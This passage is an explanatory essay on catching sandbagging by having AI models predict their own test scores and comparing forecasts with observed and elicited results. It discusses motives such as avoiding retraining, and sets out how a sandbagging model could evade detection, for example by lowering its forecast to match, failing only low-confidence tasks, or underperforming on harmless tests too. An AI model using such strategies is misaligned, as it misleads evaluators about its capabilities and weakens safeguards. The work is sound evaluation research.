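# Asking AI models to predict their own test scores as a check on sandbagging

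## What the check is and how it would be run

Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do, such as write working code, find a security flaw, or answer questions that would help someone make a pathogen. Developers and government institutes run them before a model's release, and the scores inform decisions about whether to release it and with what safeguards. Using the scores this way assumes that the model is trying. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately scores below its ability. One way to look for sandbagging is to ask the model to predict its score before it takes the test.

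Suppose a model forecasts that it will solve 70% of a set of hacking tasks but then solves only 45%. After the evaluators train it further on a few worked solutions, it solves 68%. The forecast was close to what the model could do after training, and the 45% score understated its ability. It is harder to tell whether the model held back on purpose, because a clumsy prompt or an unfamiliar tool format could produce the same three numbers.

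### Why a low score can mislead

A high score is hard to fake, because a model that breaks into a computer has shown that it can. When a model fails, evaluators infer that it lacks the ability, but this assumes the model would have succeeded if it could. Many developers' safety plans take effect only when a model does well on a dangerous-capability test, so a model that sandbags could go into use with fewer safeguards than it needs, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) extends the worry to regulation, because rules that rest on evaluations may systematically underestimate models.

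The premise often fails for ordinary reasons. For example, a model may misread the answer format or lack a tool it needs. Evaluators address this through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to try to bring out a model's full ability. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, recommends that evaluators try some basic elicitation, examine the remaining failures, and treat them differently depending on how easily more work would fix them. METR adds that this kind of active effort makes an evaluation harder to game.

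*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2024) defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". The word "strategic" excludes a model that does badly only because it got a poorly written prompt. The simplest reason a model would sandbag is that someone told it to. Van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of the time, to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping up their performance on harmless ones, and the models could do it. A developer who wants a product to pass a safety threshold has a motive to give such an instruction, or to train the model to sandbag.

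Reluctance is another reason, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and a model can express a refusal as a claim of inability. *Won't vs. Can't*, a post on sandbagging-like behaviour in Claude models, reports that Claude 3 Sonnet could draw pictures out of text characters but often claimed it couldn't when users asked for subjects it treated as harmful. A model that does the same on a test of weapons knowledge will seem to know less than it does.

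A model may also have its own stake in the result. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists the motives usually proposed in the theoretical literature, which are improving the chance of deployment, keeping capabilities, and avoiding further training that would change the model's goals. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which a note before each question presents it as part of a fictional dangerous-capability test. According to the note, the model has already answered 10 questions correctly, any model that answers more than 10 will have its capacity for sabotage removed, and a low score on the current question is the way to stay in use. Real evaluations do not state the incentive so plainly, but a model that knows enough about how developers use test scores might work it out.

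Developers can also cause hidden underperformance by accident. Taylor and colleagues mention failed attempts to delete dangerous knowledge, which hide it instead, and training against refusals that removes only the open ones. Whether to call these cases sandbagging is partly a choice of terminology, since nobody is acting strategically, but the evaluator faces the same problem either way.

### Where the idea comes from

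Asking a model directly whether it is sandbagging would be easier, but the answers are poor evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that had not been trained to sandbag, answered 11 yes-or-no questions of this kind. It wrongly answered yes to three, including whether it had been trained to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, models that sandbagged incriminated themselves no more often than models that did not. Evaluators can compare a forecast with a result. If a model predicts 70% and scores 45%, they have a discrepancy to explain, whatever the model says about its intentions.

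No single work seems to have proposed the whole check, but parts of it appear in different sources. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a precursor in which a person or company makes the predictions. In its main example, a regulator asks a developer to predict how its model will do on chosen tests, prevents the developer from running those tests first, and judges the predictions against a standard. The purpose is to find out how well developers understand their models.

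The closest early link between a model's forecasts of itself and the detection of sandbagging is a July 2025 post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025). The researchers collected models' predictions of their success on coding tasks and calculated what would happen if the models used those predictions to aim for a lower score. In that work, the sandbagging model uses the forecast and the evaluator sees only the resulting score, whereas in the check the evaluator uses the forecast. Taylor and colleagues also list related detection methods that they did not investigate, including "model self-evaluations" and techniques based on a model's uncertainty or calibration. There appears to be no published trial of the whole procedure, from recording a forecast to eliciting a score.

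### The procedure

Put together from these parts, the check would run as follows.

1. The evaluator describes the test to the model: the subject, the kind of task, the tools and time available, and how the grading works. The description leaves out the answers.
2. In a conversation separate from the test, the evaluator asks for an overall forecast (the percentage of tasks the model would solve) and, if the model may see the tasks, a probability of success on each one.
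3. The evaluator records the forecasts so that nobody can change them afterwards. One way is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that would no longer match if anyone edited a single digit.
4. The model takes the test in fresh conversations, with no access to the forecasts. This gives the observed score.
5. The evaluator works to raise performance with better prompts, better tools and, where possible, further training. This gives the elicited score.
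6. The evaluator compares the three numbers.

The forecast gap is the forecast minus the observed score, 25 percentage points in the opening example. The elicitation gap is the elicited score minus the observed score, 23 points in the same example. One gap can be large when the other is small. An overconfident model can have a large forecast gap without hiding any ability, and a sandbagging model can avoid a forecast gap by lowering its forecast to match its score.

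Step 3 protects against people more than against the model. Without it, a developer with a product to release could rerun the question until the forecast suited the result.

Step 5, training the model, takes the most resources and is sometimes impossible. The AI Security Institute, the British government body behind much of the auditing work, notes in its summary *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that outside testers do not always have permission to train the model, and that training is awkward for open-ended tasks where nobody can easily demonstrate a perfect answer. Without training, a tester has only the forecast, the observed score and any improvement from better prompting, so an extra signal that takes little effort to collect would be most useful here.

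### Choices in asking for the forecast

The evaluator should ask the model what it would score if it did its best under the same conditions as the test (tools, time, number of attempts). If the question is only "What will you score?", a model that intends to fail can truthfully give a low number, and the check won't detect the sandbagging. Both questions have the same answer for a model that is trying, so an evaluator could also ask them in separate conversations and see whether the answers differ.

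Evaluators also have to decide how much of the test to show the model. A bare description reveals the least about the test but gives the model little to base a prediction on. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) studied language models that forecast benchmark results from descriptions. The models gave useful signals about which tests were harder but had trouble predicting the actual scores, which is what this check requires.

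Sample tasks help the model judge the difficulty if they resemble the rest. Showing the model every task lets it estimate its probability of success on each, and the evidence suggests that this improves its forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own measured behaviour across nine evaluations, one of them a capability test. On the capability test, the correlation between a model's predictions and its results across subjects was 0.06 when the model had only a description, 0.10 when it also saw its own results on other subjects, and 0.43 when it saw the exact questions.

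When the researchers showed the models the same questions and asked how "capable AI agents in general" would do, the correlation was 0.40, close to the 0.43 for self-forecasts, so the self-forecasts mostly reflected which subjects are hard for everyone. The average result of the other models, which requires no forecast from the tested model, reached 0.83. These correlations measure how well the subjects were ranked, not how well the overall score was predicted. Mostly the same subjects are hard for every model, which also left little specific to any one model to predict. Still, the results suggest that evaluators could use a forecast about AI models in general as a control. If it agrees with the self-forecast, the self-forecast may add nothing to what the scores of comparable models already show.

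Showing the model every task before it forecasts its score could help it sandbag. If anything carries over from the forecasting conversation to the test, a model that intends to fail can choose its failures in advance and make them look natural. Fresh conversations are meant to prevent this, and testers would need to switch off or wipe the memory of any agent whose memory persists between conversations.

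The model should also not see the correct answers when it predicts its score. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reveals the correct answer to the model and asks how likely the model's own answer would be to match it. That is a reasonable way to study self-knowledge, but in a check on sandbagging it would invite hindsight bias, since a question tends to look easier when the answer is shown.

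One attempt per task is not enough to check a forecast. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The model therefore has to forecast how often it will succeed, and the same researchers compare each forecast with several independent attempts. In one of their examples, the model gives the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so its accuracy is zero. Forecasts also vary from run to run, so an evaluator would want to average several of them.

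The number of tasks also limits how well the check works. With 100 tasks attempted once each, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 25-point gap between the predicted and actual scores is very unlikely to be noise. With 20 tasks, the standard error is about 11 points, and the same gap is only a little over twice that. This is a practical problem because many tests of dangerous capabilities use long, expensive tasks and have few of them.

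The evaluator has to decide whether to tell the model what the forecast is for. Disclosing the purpose is honest, but it also shows a model trying to hide its ability which number to lower. Withholding the purpose avoids this only if the model cannot infer it, and a model asked to predict its score on a hacking test just before taking one could easily do so. The evaluator can measure the effect of disclosure by stating the purpose in half of the conversations, leaving it out of the others, and comparing the forecasts. *Propensities Please* makes a similar comparison between a note about the test's consequences and a plain condition in which the model sees only the task. Forecasts may shift even without any plan to deceive. Blandfort and Pawar found that models reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their finding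 is about conduct such as misuse, not skill, but a model that treats hacking ability as undesirable could understate it in the same way.

The last choice concerns reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. When asked whether it can solve a short programming problem, such a model may solve it first and then report that it can. Its stated confidence is then a judgement on finished work, which Barkan and colleagues call after-the-fact confidence. They wanted to measure in-advance confidence. For their later paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models about 1,140 Python tasks, with the forecast and the attempt in separate prompts. They set the reasoning budget to zero so that the models had to forecast before doing the work.

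The paper lists as a significant limitation that a model with its reasoning switched off is not the model people will use. In another experiment, the researchers left the reasoning on and chose software-repair tasks that need many tool calls, which are too long for a model to complete in its reasoning. That seems the better solution for evaluating agents. Asking for a forecast from a description alone also avoids the problem, because the model has no task to solve yet. If the evaluator can read the reasoning, a correct solution in the forecasting conversation directly proves the model's ability and makes a later failure on the same task look odd.

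### Scoring the forecasts

A gap between a model's predicted and actual scores means little until the evaluator knows how good the model's forecasts are on tests where it has no reason to hold back. There are several measures of forecast quality, and they can give different results. For example, a model might estimate its chance of success on each of five tasks and then attempt each task once.

| Task | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
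|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | solved | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.85 | failed | 0.7225 |
| C | 0.75 | solved | 0.0625 |
| D | 0.60 | failed | 0.3600 |
| E | 0.35 | failed | 0.1225 |

The model's forecasts for the five tasks average 0.70, so it predicts that it will solve 70% of them. If it had separately forecast an overall score of 50%, the two forecasts would conflict, and anyone relying on either should know that. It solves two of the five, or 40%. Overconfidence is the average predicted success minus the actual success, here 30 percentage points. The forecast gap is calculated the same way, but calling the gap "overconfidence" assumes that the model tried.

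Calibration is a stricter standard than predicting the average score correctly. A model is well calibrated if it solves about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of solving, about 30% of those it gives a 30% chance, and so on. If a model gives 90% to half of the tasks and 10% to the other half, but solves 50% of each, its average prediction is right and its calibration is bad. Five tasks are far too few to judge calibration.

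Discrimination is a model's ability to tell the tasks it will solve from the tasks it will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. The example has two solved tasks and three failed ones, which makes six pairs. Task A had a higher forecast than all three failed tasks, and Task C had a higher forecast than D and E but not B. The solved task therefore had the higher forecast in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

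The Brier score combines these qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a solved task as 1 and a failed one as 0, so lower is better. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.27, and dividing by five gives 0.254. Forecasting 0.5 for every task, which requires no knowledge of the tasks, would score 0.25. This model ranks the tasks well but still scores slightly worse than that because its forecasts are too high.

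That kind of error is easy to correct. Subtracting 0.30 from every forecast lowers the average to 0.40, which matches the result, and reduces the Brier score to 0.164. The AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order of the tasks does not change. An evaluator can make this correction if they know that the model habitually overshoots by 30 points, but that figure has to come from other tests on which the model had no reason to fail. Taking the correction from the suspect test itself would bring the forecast gap to zero by construction, hiding any sandbagging along with the overconfidence.

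## What a gap between forecast and score can show

When the forecast and the score disagree, the evaluator has to infer the cause. The model could be overconfident or sandbagging, or a tool could have kept crashing. The table below shows the pattern to expect under each explanation, using invented scores in percent. It assumes that elicitation works perfectly, so the elicited score is exactly what the model can do.

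| Explanation | Forecast | Observed score | Elicited score | Forecast gap | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and calibrated | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest but overconfident | 70 | 45 | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Honest but underconfident | 45 | 70 | 70 | −25 | 0 |
| Underperforming, honest forecast | 70 | 45 | 70 | 25 | 25 |
| Underperforming, matching low forecast | 45 | 45 | 70 | 0 | 25 |
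| Refusals or a broken test setup | 70 | 45 | 70 | 25 | 25 |
| Cheating that inflates the score | 45 | 70 | 45, after the evaluator closes the loophole | −25 | −25 |

Underperformance with an honest forecast matches a broken test setup in every column. The evaluator cannot tell the two apart using the three numbers alone and needs other evidence, such as refusals and error messages in the transcripts. A restriction that the developer deliberately added without telling the tester would also produce this pattern.

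Without an elicited score, more of the rows become impossible to tell apart. A forecast of 70 and a score of 45 then fits overconfidence and sandbagging equally well, and a sandbagging model that forecasts 45 looks the same as an honest model that can only score 45.

A model that expects to solve 45% of the tasks by itself, and then finds answers online, will beat its forecast and look underconfident until someone discovers the loophole. Closing the loophole lowers the score, whereas elicitation normally raises it. The US standards agency NIST mentions a case in which performance fell by about 15% after the testing company Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many benchmarks.

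In practice, elicitation can also err in both directions. If it fails to bring out a hidden ability, the sandbagging model that forecast 70 and scored 45 will still score 45 afterward, and will look overconfident. If training teaches the model something new, an honest but overconfident model with the same forecast and first score might rise to 65, and look like a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of their sandbagging models, but sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

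A model can be overconfident and sandbag at the same time. Suppose it forecasts 90%, scores 45% and reaches 70% after elicitation. The 45-point gap between forecast and score then consists of 25 points of hidden ability (elicited minus observed) and 20 points of overconfidence (forecast minus elicited). These two parts always add up to the gap. An evaluator with a trustworthy elicited score can calculate both. An evaluator without one has to estimate the overconfidence another way, which accounts for most of the difficulty in using the check.

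A low forecast is harder to check than a high one for a formal reason. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an AI system by which inputs it can tell apart, and considers its claims about whether two inputs differ. If the system claims to see a difference that it can't see, a test can expose the claim, because the system has to give both inputs the same reply. If it does see a difference but denies it, no behavioural test can refute the denial, because the system can reply as though the inputs were the same.

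Telling inputs apart is a narrower ability than scoring well on a test, but the asymmetry applies to both, because a model can perform below its ability but cannot perform above it without cheating. The proof covers only what an evaluator can learn from the model's replies. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so, in Mahran's framework, produces a different agent. Training may therefore still bring out an ability that the original model denied having.

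### A worked example with invented numbers

Mahran also points out that a behaviour is evidence of concealment only when combined with an assumption about how honest agents behave, because for any behaviour, some honest agent would do the same. For this check, the assumption is about how large honest models' forecast gaps are and how much they vary.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that honest models have gaps averaging 20 points because they are overconfident. Sandbagging models have gaps averaging 40 points because they are just as overconfident and also hide 20 points of ability. In both groups, the gaps follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Before the test, the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is sandbagging.

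The model's gap is 40 points, which is the average for sandbagging models and two standard deviations above the average for honest ones. The height of a normal curve two standard deviations from its centre is e⁻², or about 0.135, of its height at the centre. A sandbagging model is therefore about 7.4 times as likely as an honest one to produce a 40-point gap. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of 5 to 95 by this likelihood ratio gives odds of about 37 to 95, or a 28% chance that the model is sandbagging.

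So the gap is twice the honest average and the model is still probably honest. The same calculation for other gaps gives the following.

| Forecast gap | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.14 | 0.7% |
| 30 points | 1 | 5% |
| 40 points | 7.4 | 28% |
| 50 points | 55 | 74% |

A 20-point gap is evidence against sandbagging, because a sandbagging model would usually miss its forecast by more. A 30-point gap is equally likely with or without sandbagging, so the evaluator's estimate of the probability of sandbagging stays at 5%. Sandbagging becomes the more likely explanation only when the gap reaches about 45 points.

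A large gap is also weaker evidence of sandbagging when the test has fewer tasks. On a test with 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the standard deviation of 10 describes real differences between models, adding this sampling error widens both curves to a standard deviation of about 10.6. The chance of sandbagging after a 40-point gap then falls from 28% to 24%. With only 20 tasks, the chance falls to 11%.

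The prior has a larger effect, and it is mostly guesswork. After a 40-point gap, an evaluator who started with a 1% probability of sandbagging ends at 7%, while one who started at 20% ends at 65%. Two careful people could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the model is probably sandbagging, though they should agree on the likelihood ratio if they agree on how honest models behave.

Honest models do not all misjudge their scores in the same direction. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated their scores on programming tasks after finishing them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average, while Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself more than 10 points too low. On two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%, Opus 5 gave itself 86%. The agents were judging finished work, and the errors could be different in forecasts made beforehand.

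If forecasts do vary in this way, one table for all models would be badly wrong for some of them. For example, if a model's honest gaps average −10 points and sandbagging would again add 20, a gap of 20 points would give a likelihood ratio of 55 and a 74% chance of sandbagging, while the table above gives 0.7%. The evaluator therefore needs to know the particular model's usual gap when it isn't sandbagging.

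### Subtracting the gap on harmless tasks

An evaluator can learn how far a model's forecasts usually miss by running the same procedure on tasks where the model has no reason to hold back. For example, the evaluator could pair a hacking test with an ordinary programming test that is about as hard and uses the same tools. If the model's forecast exceeds its score by 40 points on hacking and 25 on programming, subtracting one gap from the other removes the overconfidence the two tests share and leaves 15 points to explain.

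Subtracting one gap from the other adds noise. With 200 tasks in each test, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 5 points. The remaining 15 points are therefore three standard errors from zero, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

Matching the tasks is harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that overconfidence varied with the set of questions and, in one set with four levels of difficulty, grew as the questions became harder. A hacking test that is slightly harder than the programming test would therefore leave a gap after subtraction even if the model was trying on both. The evaluator has to judge the tests' difficulty from something other than the model's own scores, such as other models' results or the time human experts need, because a sandbagging model makes the hacking test look harder than it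 is.

The gap between forecast and score can also depend on the subject, apart from difficulty. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they answered, with 1,800 samples in each domain. Confidence after answering was generally a somewhat better guide to whether the answer was right, and the improvement was largest in mathematics. Models seem to learn a lot from working through a mathematics problem that they can't tell from the question, so a forecast made beforehand is based on less information. The gap from a test of factual recall would therefore be the wrong correction for a mathematics-heavy test.

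The harmlessness of the comparison task can itself cause a mismatch. The models that Blandfort and Pawar studied understated their own harmful behaviour, but on the capability test they predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general. Skill at ordinary programming is plainly desirable, whereas skill at hacking is also a possible harm. A favourable self-description might therefore include a higher forecast for programming and a lower one for hacking. That would shrink the hacking gap relative to the programming gap and could hide some sandbagging.

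Asking the same questions in two different wordings avoids most of the matching problem. *Playing Dumb*, a post about detecting sandbagging, describes a set of biosecurity questions, each worded once like a formal test and once like casual conversation, and compares accuracy on the two versions. An evaluator could compare forecast gaps in the same way, with the subject and the underlying knowledge held constant. This works only if the model takes the casual version for a real conversation. Casual wording may also make a question easier or harder to understand, which would look like a change in effort.

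Any comparison between tests fails if the model sandbags on both. In the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, a red team built models to evade detection. The team made one of them underperform on many kinds of task, including harmless ones, because it expected this to make the model's profile look less suspicious. Subtracting one of that model's lowered scores from another would remove much of the evidence of sandbagging.

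### Looking at individual tasks

If the model gave a probability of solving each task, the evaluator can look at which tasks it failed. A failure on a task that the model gave a 95% chance of solving needs an explanation, whereas a failure on one it gave a 50% chance is unremarkable.

A failure is stronger evidence of sandbagging when the model forecast a high chance of success. Suppose a sandbagging model deliberately fails half of the tasks it could solve, but its forecasts are honest and well calibrated. On a task with a forecast 95% chance of success, an honest model fails 5% of the time and the sandbagging model fails 52.5% of the time, so one failure multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 10.5. On a task with a 50% forecast, the failure rates are 50% and 75%, so one failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Each success halves the odds in both cases. The average gap between forecast and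 score loses this information because it treats all failures alike.

If a model is overconfident, a surprising failure is weaker evidence of sandbagging, but it is still evidence. Suppose harmless tests show that the model solves only 80% of the tasks it gives itself a 95% chance of solving. The failure rates then become 20% without sandbagging and 60% with it, so one failure multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 3. The evaluator should correct for overconfidence before counting surprising failures.

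Multiplying these numbers together for every failed task without looking at what happened would also be a mistake, because the failures may share a cause. A missing software package could cause 30 confident failures at once, which together would be one piece of evidence about one package. Confident failures are often few enough for a person to read. Someone who reads 15 or 20 transcripts will usually notice a missing package quickly, and may also notice a model that abandons a working solution.

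Researchers who study exams have a well-developed version of this idea called item response theory. In its usual form, the probability that a test-taker passes an item is a logistic function of a(θ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Knowing a and b for each item, an analyst can estimate someone's ability and then calculate how improbable their pattern of passes and failures is at that ability. Someone who fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if their total score looks normal.

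Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this on language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They used the answers of up to 192 models to estimate the difficulty of items in eight safety benchmarks. To imitate sandbagging, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 harmful requests, where a refusal counts as a pass. They set their test for sandbagging so that it would flag 10% of ordinary models.

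The alarm worked well when the models changed their behaviour on only some items. It caught 90% of runs in which the instruction covered a single category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase switched the behaviour on. It caught only 35% of runs in which the instruction applied to every item, because a model that is more cautious throughout looks the same as a different, more cautious model. Comparing the model's results with its earlier ones caught 84% of those runs, and the two methods together caught 94–97% of each kind of run.

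These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a somewhat different problem. The models were hiding a willingness to comply with harmful requests rather than a skill, and they did so because of a prompt. The researchers warn that models trained to evade such methods might be harder to catch. Flagging a model when either method finds something will also produce more false alarms than using the person-fit test alone. The comparison with earlier results assumes that the model was behaving normally when it produced them. The question difficulties came from other models' answers, not from the tested model's forecasts, which may be much less accurate.

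A sandbagging model could also choose its failures to avoid suspicion. In their July 2025 post, Barkan and colleagues describe a model that sees the whole test in advance and deliberately fails only the tasks it is least confident about. An evaluator would expect it to fail those tasks anyway, and it still passes the tasks with the highest forecasts.

A model that sees one task at a time cannot plan like this. It could instead use the strategy that Barkan and colleagues describe, aiming for the same chance of success on every task. To score 40%, it would have to deliberately fail about 58% of the tasks it is 95% sure it can solve. This would produce many failures on tasks the model was confident it could solve. The forecasts would also barely distinguish solved tasks from failed ones, so the AUROC would drop towards 0.5. Task-by-task analysis therefore works best when the model cannot see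 the whole test or carry a plan from one task to the next.

### Asking an outsider

The methods so far depend on an honest forecast. If a sandbagging model forecasts 45% and scores 45%, there is no gap and there may be few surprising failures. An independent estimate of what the model should score can still expose the sandbagging. If that estimate is 68%, both the forecast and the score look low.

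The independent estimate can come from the model's results on other tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering about 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model explain most of the differences in scores. One tracks general ability, and the other reflects which kinds of task the model is relatively good at. Their method uses this pattern to fill in missing scores. When they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points.

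The check would more realistically be used on a new model. For each of 27 models, the researchers predicted scores using only data on earlier models and a few of the model's own known scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last two figures somewhat understate the error, because the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with zero error. Even so, a prediction within 5 or 10 points would be accurate enough for a 23-point shortfall to stand out.

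Without any known scores, the estimate is much rougher. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, GPT-5 predicted results from descriptions of the tests and was off by 14.6 points on average. On a smaller set, its average error was 13.6 points, compared with 19.6 for human experts. With errors that large, a 20-point shortfall could easily go unnoticed.

An outside prediction of a model's results may even be better than the model's own. On the capability test used by Blandfort and Pawar, a model's results had a correlation of 0.43 with its own forecasts and 0.62 with the average of the forecasts other models had made about themselves. An evaluator with a good outside prediction could therefore do without the self-forecast. The self-forecast would still be useful when it contradicts the observed score and agrees with the outside prediction, since the evaluator would then have two separate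 reasons to expect a better result.

The outsider's estimate depends on the model's other scores, so it will be too low if the model sandbags on every test. Predictions are also less reliable when few other models have taken the test or when no similar benchmark exists, and a new, private test of dangerous abilities could have both problems. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a few of their predictions were far off, which the median error does not show. They give 90% prediction intervals with their predictions, and an evaluator should check the interval before treating a low score as suspicious.

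Some models will also be truly worse at a dangerous subject than their general ability suggests, for instance because the developer removed material on pathogens from the training data. The prediction would be too high for such a model, and more effective removal would make it look more like the model was sandbagging.

### A reason to investigate, or proof of intent

Evaluators could use a gap between forecast and score to support the claim that the result deserves more testing, or the stronger claim that the model underperformed on purpose. The first claim can rest on much weaker evidence, because a mistake would only lead to some extra work.

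Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are sandbagging. With the invented numbers from the worked example, an evaluator who investigates every gap of at least 30 points will look into about 42 of the sandbagging models and 151 honest ones. Raising the threshold to 40 points cuts the honest ones to about 22 but misses half of the sandbagging models. The lower threshold is clearly worth using if the follow-up means reading some transcripts and trying a better prompt, but the evaluator might prefer the higher one if it means weeks of training experiments. GovAI similarly suggests that developers should investigate and check their safeguards when a model's capabilities are higher than they predicted.

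No forecast gap can prove intent, however large it is. The worked example left out broken test setups, which can also produce gaps. Suppose that 2% of honest models run into a broken setup, and that this produces the same distribution of gaps as sandbagging. Honest models will then show a gap of any given size at least 2% as often as sandbagging models do, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 50. Starting from a prior of 5%, the chance of sandbagging can never exceed about 72%, even with a gap of 80 points. To be more certain than that, the evaluator has to rule out a broken setup by looking at what the model did.

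A large elicitation gap is stronger evidence, since it shows that the low score understated what the model can reach. It doesn't show why, though, and either refusals or something the model learned during the training could explain the gap. Taylor and colleagues therefore treat removing underperformance and detecting sandbagging as separate problems, and they did the first much more reliably. They also call their own sandbagging models an imperfect stand-in for models that sandbag strategically, because they trained theirs directly to underperform and the models didn't need to reason about any goal.

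To support a claim about intent, the evaluator needs evidence about what caused the low score. The model's written reasoning might contain a plan to fail. The evaluator can also give the model the same tasks with and without a statement that a high score will lead to restrictions. If the model scores 45% with the statement and 68% without it, the incentive probably caused the difference. Because any extra text might lower the score, the evaluator would want to repeat the experiment with several wordings, including some that mention an irrelevant consequence.

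An evaluator can act on the result before knowing whether the model underperformed on purpose. If training raises a hacking score from 45% to 68%, the developer should choose safeguards for a score of 68%, whether the model was sandbagging, refusing or struggling with the tools. Intent matters more for interpreting the model's other results. A developer can fix a faulty tool and carry on, but a model that underperformed on purpose in one test may have done the same in tests that nobody checked for sandbagging.

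## Why a model might not forecast honestly

Unlike a weather forecaster, a model that forecasts its own test score can affect the outcome. It can make almost any low forecast come true by failing enough tasks. The worked examples so far assumed that an honest model's forecast is its best guess. Whether a model has reason to give its best guess depends on what else it could gain.

Some of the incentives come from training. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, and a developer who wants accurate self-forecasts would naturally reward accuracy. Other incentives may come from what happens after the test.

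### Rewarding accuracy alone

Suppose the developer asks for a forecast on each task and penalises the model by the squared error, as in the Brier score. The model can solve one task 60% of the time. If it forecasts 0.6 and tries its best, its loss is 0.16 when it succeeds and 0.36 when it fails, for an expected loss of 0.24. If it forecasts 0 and submits a blank answer, its loss is 0.

An honest model with success probability p has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is above zero for every task whose result is uncertain. Even on a task that the model solves 95% of the time, the expected loss is 0.0475, and the model could reduce it to zero by forecasting certain failure and then failing on purpose. Other standard formulas have the same flaw. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest expected reward by reporting its true belief. A model that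 forecasts failure and then fails on purpose has reported its true belief, so the rule gives it no reason to do well on the task.

Rewarding solved tasks removes the incentive to fail on purpose. If each solved task adds R to the score, a model that tries and honestly forecasts its chance of success, p, expects pR − p(1 − p), while a model that deliberately fails and forecasts failure gets zero. Trying is therefore better whenever R is more than 1 − p. For a task with a 60% chance of success, R has to exceed 0.4. A reward of 1, equal to the largest possible Brier penalty, is enough for any task that the model has some chance of solving.

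The incentive to fail is much weaker when the model forecasts only its overall score. On 100 tasks with a 60% chance each, the share solved varies by about 5 points around 60%, and the expected squared error is 0.24/100, or 0.0024. Failing every task and forecasting zero would remove this error, but the reduction is only a hundredth of the reduction per task when the model forecasts each task separately. A reward of just over 0.004 for a perfect score, with proportionally smaller rewards for lower scores, would outweigh it.

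This assumes that the model knows it solves 60% of such tasks. If it thinks its ability is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected squared error of about 0.042, and adding more tasks hardly reduces it. The model could instead forecast 40% and deliberately perform at that level whichever is true, which brings the expected error back down to 0.0024. To make full effort the better choice, the reward for a perfect score must then be about 0.2, roughly 50 times as large as before. A model with poor self-knowledge therefore gains more by steering its score towards a level it is sure it can reach.

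*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies nearly the same problem in people. A company wants to know whether a worker will take a photograph during the day or at night tomorrow, and pays her according to how well the probabilities she states match what she does. She prefers daytime if it is sunny and night if it rains, and has no preference if it is cloudy. The paper proves that her best declaration is guaranteed to match her later behaviour only if the payment is a strictly proper scoring rule, under which any dishonest report earns less than the honest one.

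The declaration comes true partly because the worker adapts to it. In Oka and colleagues' example, she doesn't mind whether she works by day when it is cloudy, but deciding in advance to do so is worth 13.29 to her, against 12.92 for tossing a coin, because her behaviour becomes easier to predict. If the maximum bonus rose from 5 to 10, her best plan would be to declare that she will work by day and then do so even in the rain. Oka and colleagues show that the value lost in this way can never exceed the maximum bonus. This is a reason to keep the reward for accurate self-forecasts small compared with the reward for doing well.

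### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the outcome directly. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, its readers may withdraw their money and cause one. Similarly, if a language model's forecast stays in the conversation during the test, it could pull the model's score toward the prediction, since models tend to write text consistent with what came before.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses this case mathematically. In the paper, f(p) is the forecaster's belief after it announces the forecast p. A forecast is honest if it is a fixed point, where f(p) = p, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after taking the announcement's effect into account. The paper's version of the bank run has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%.

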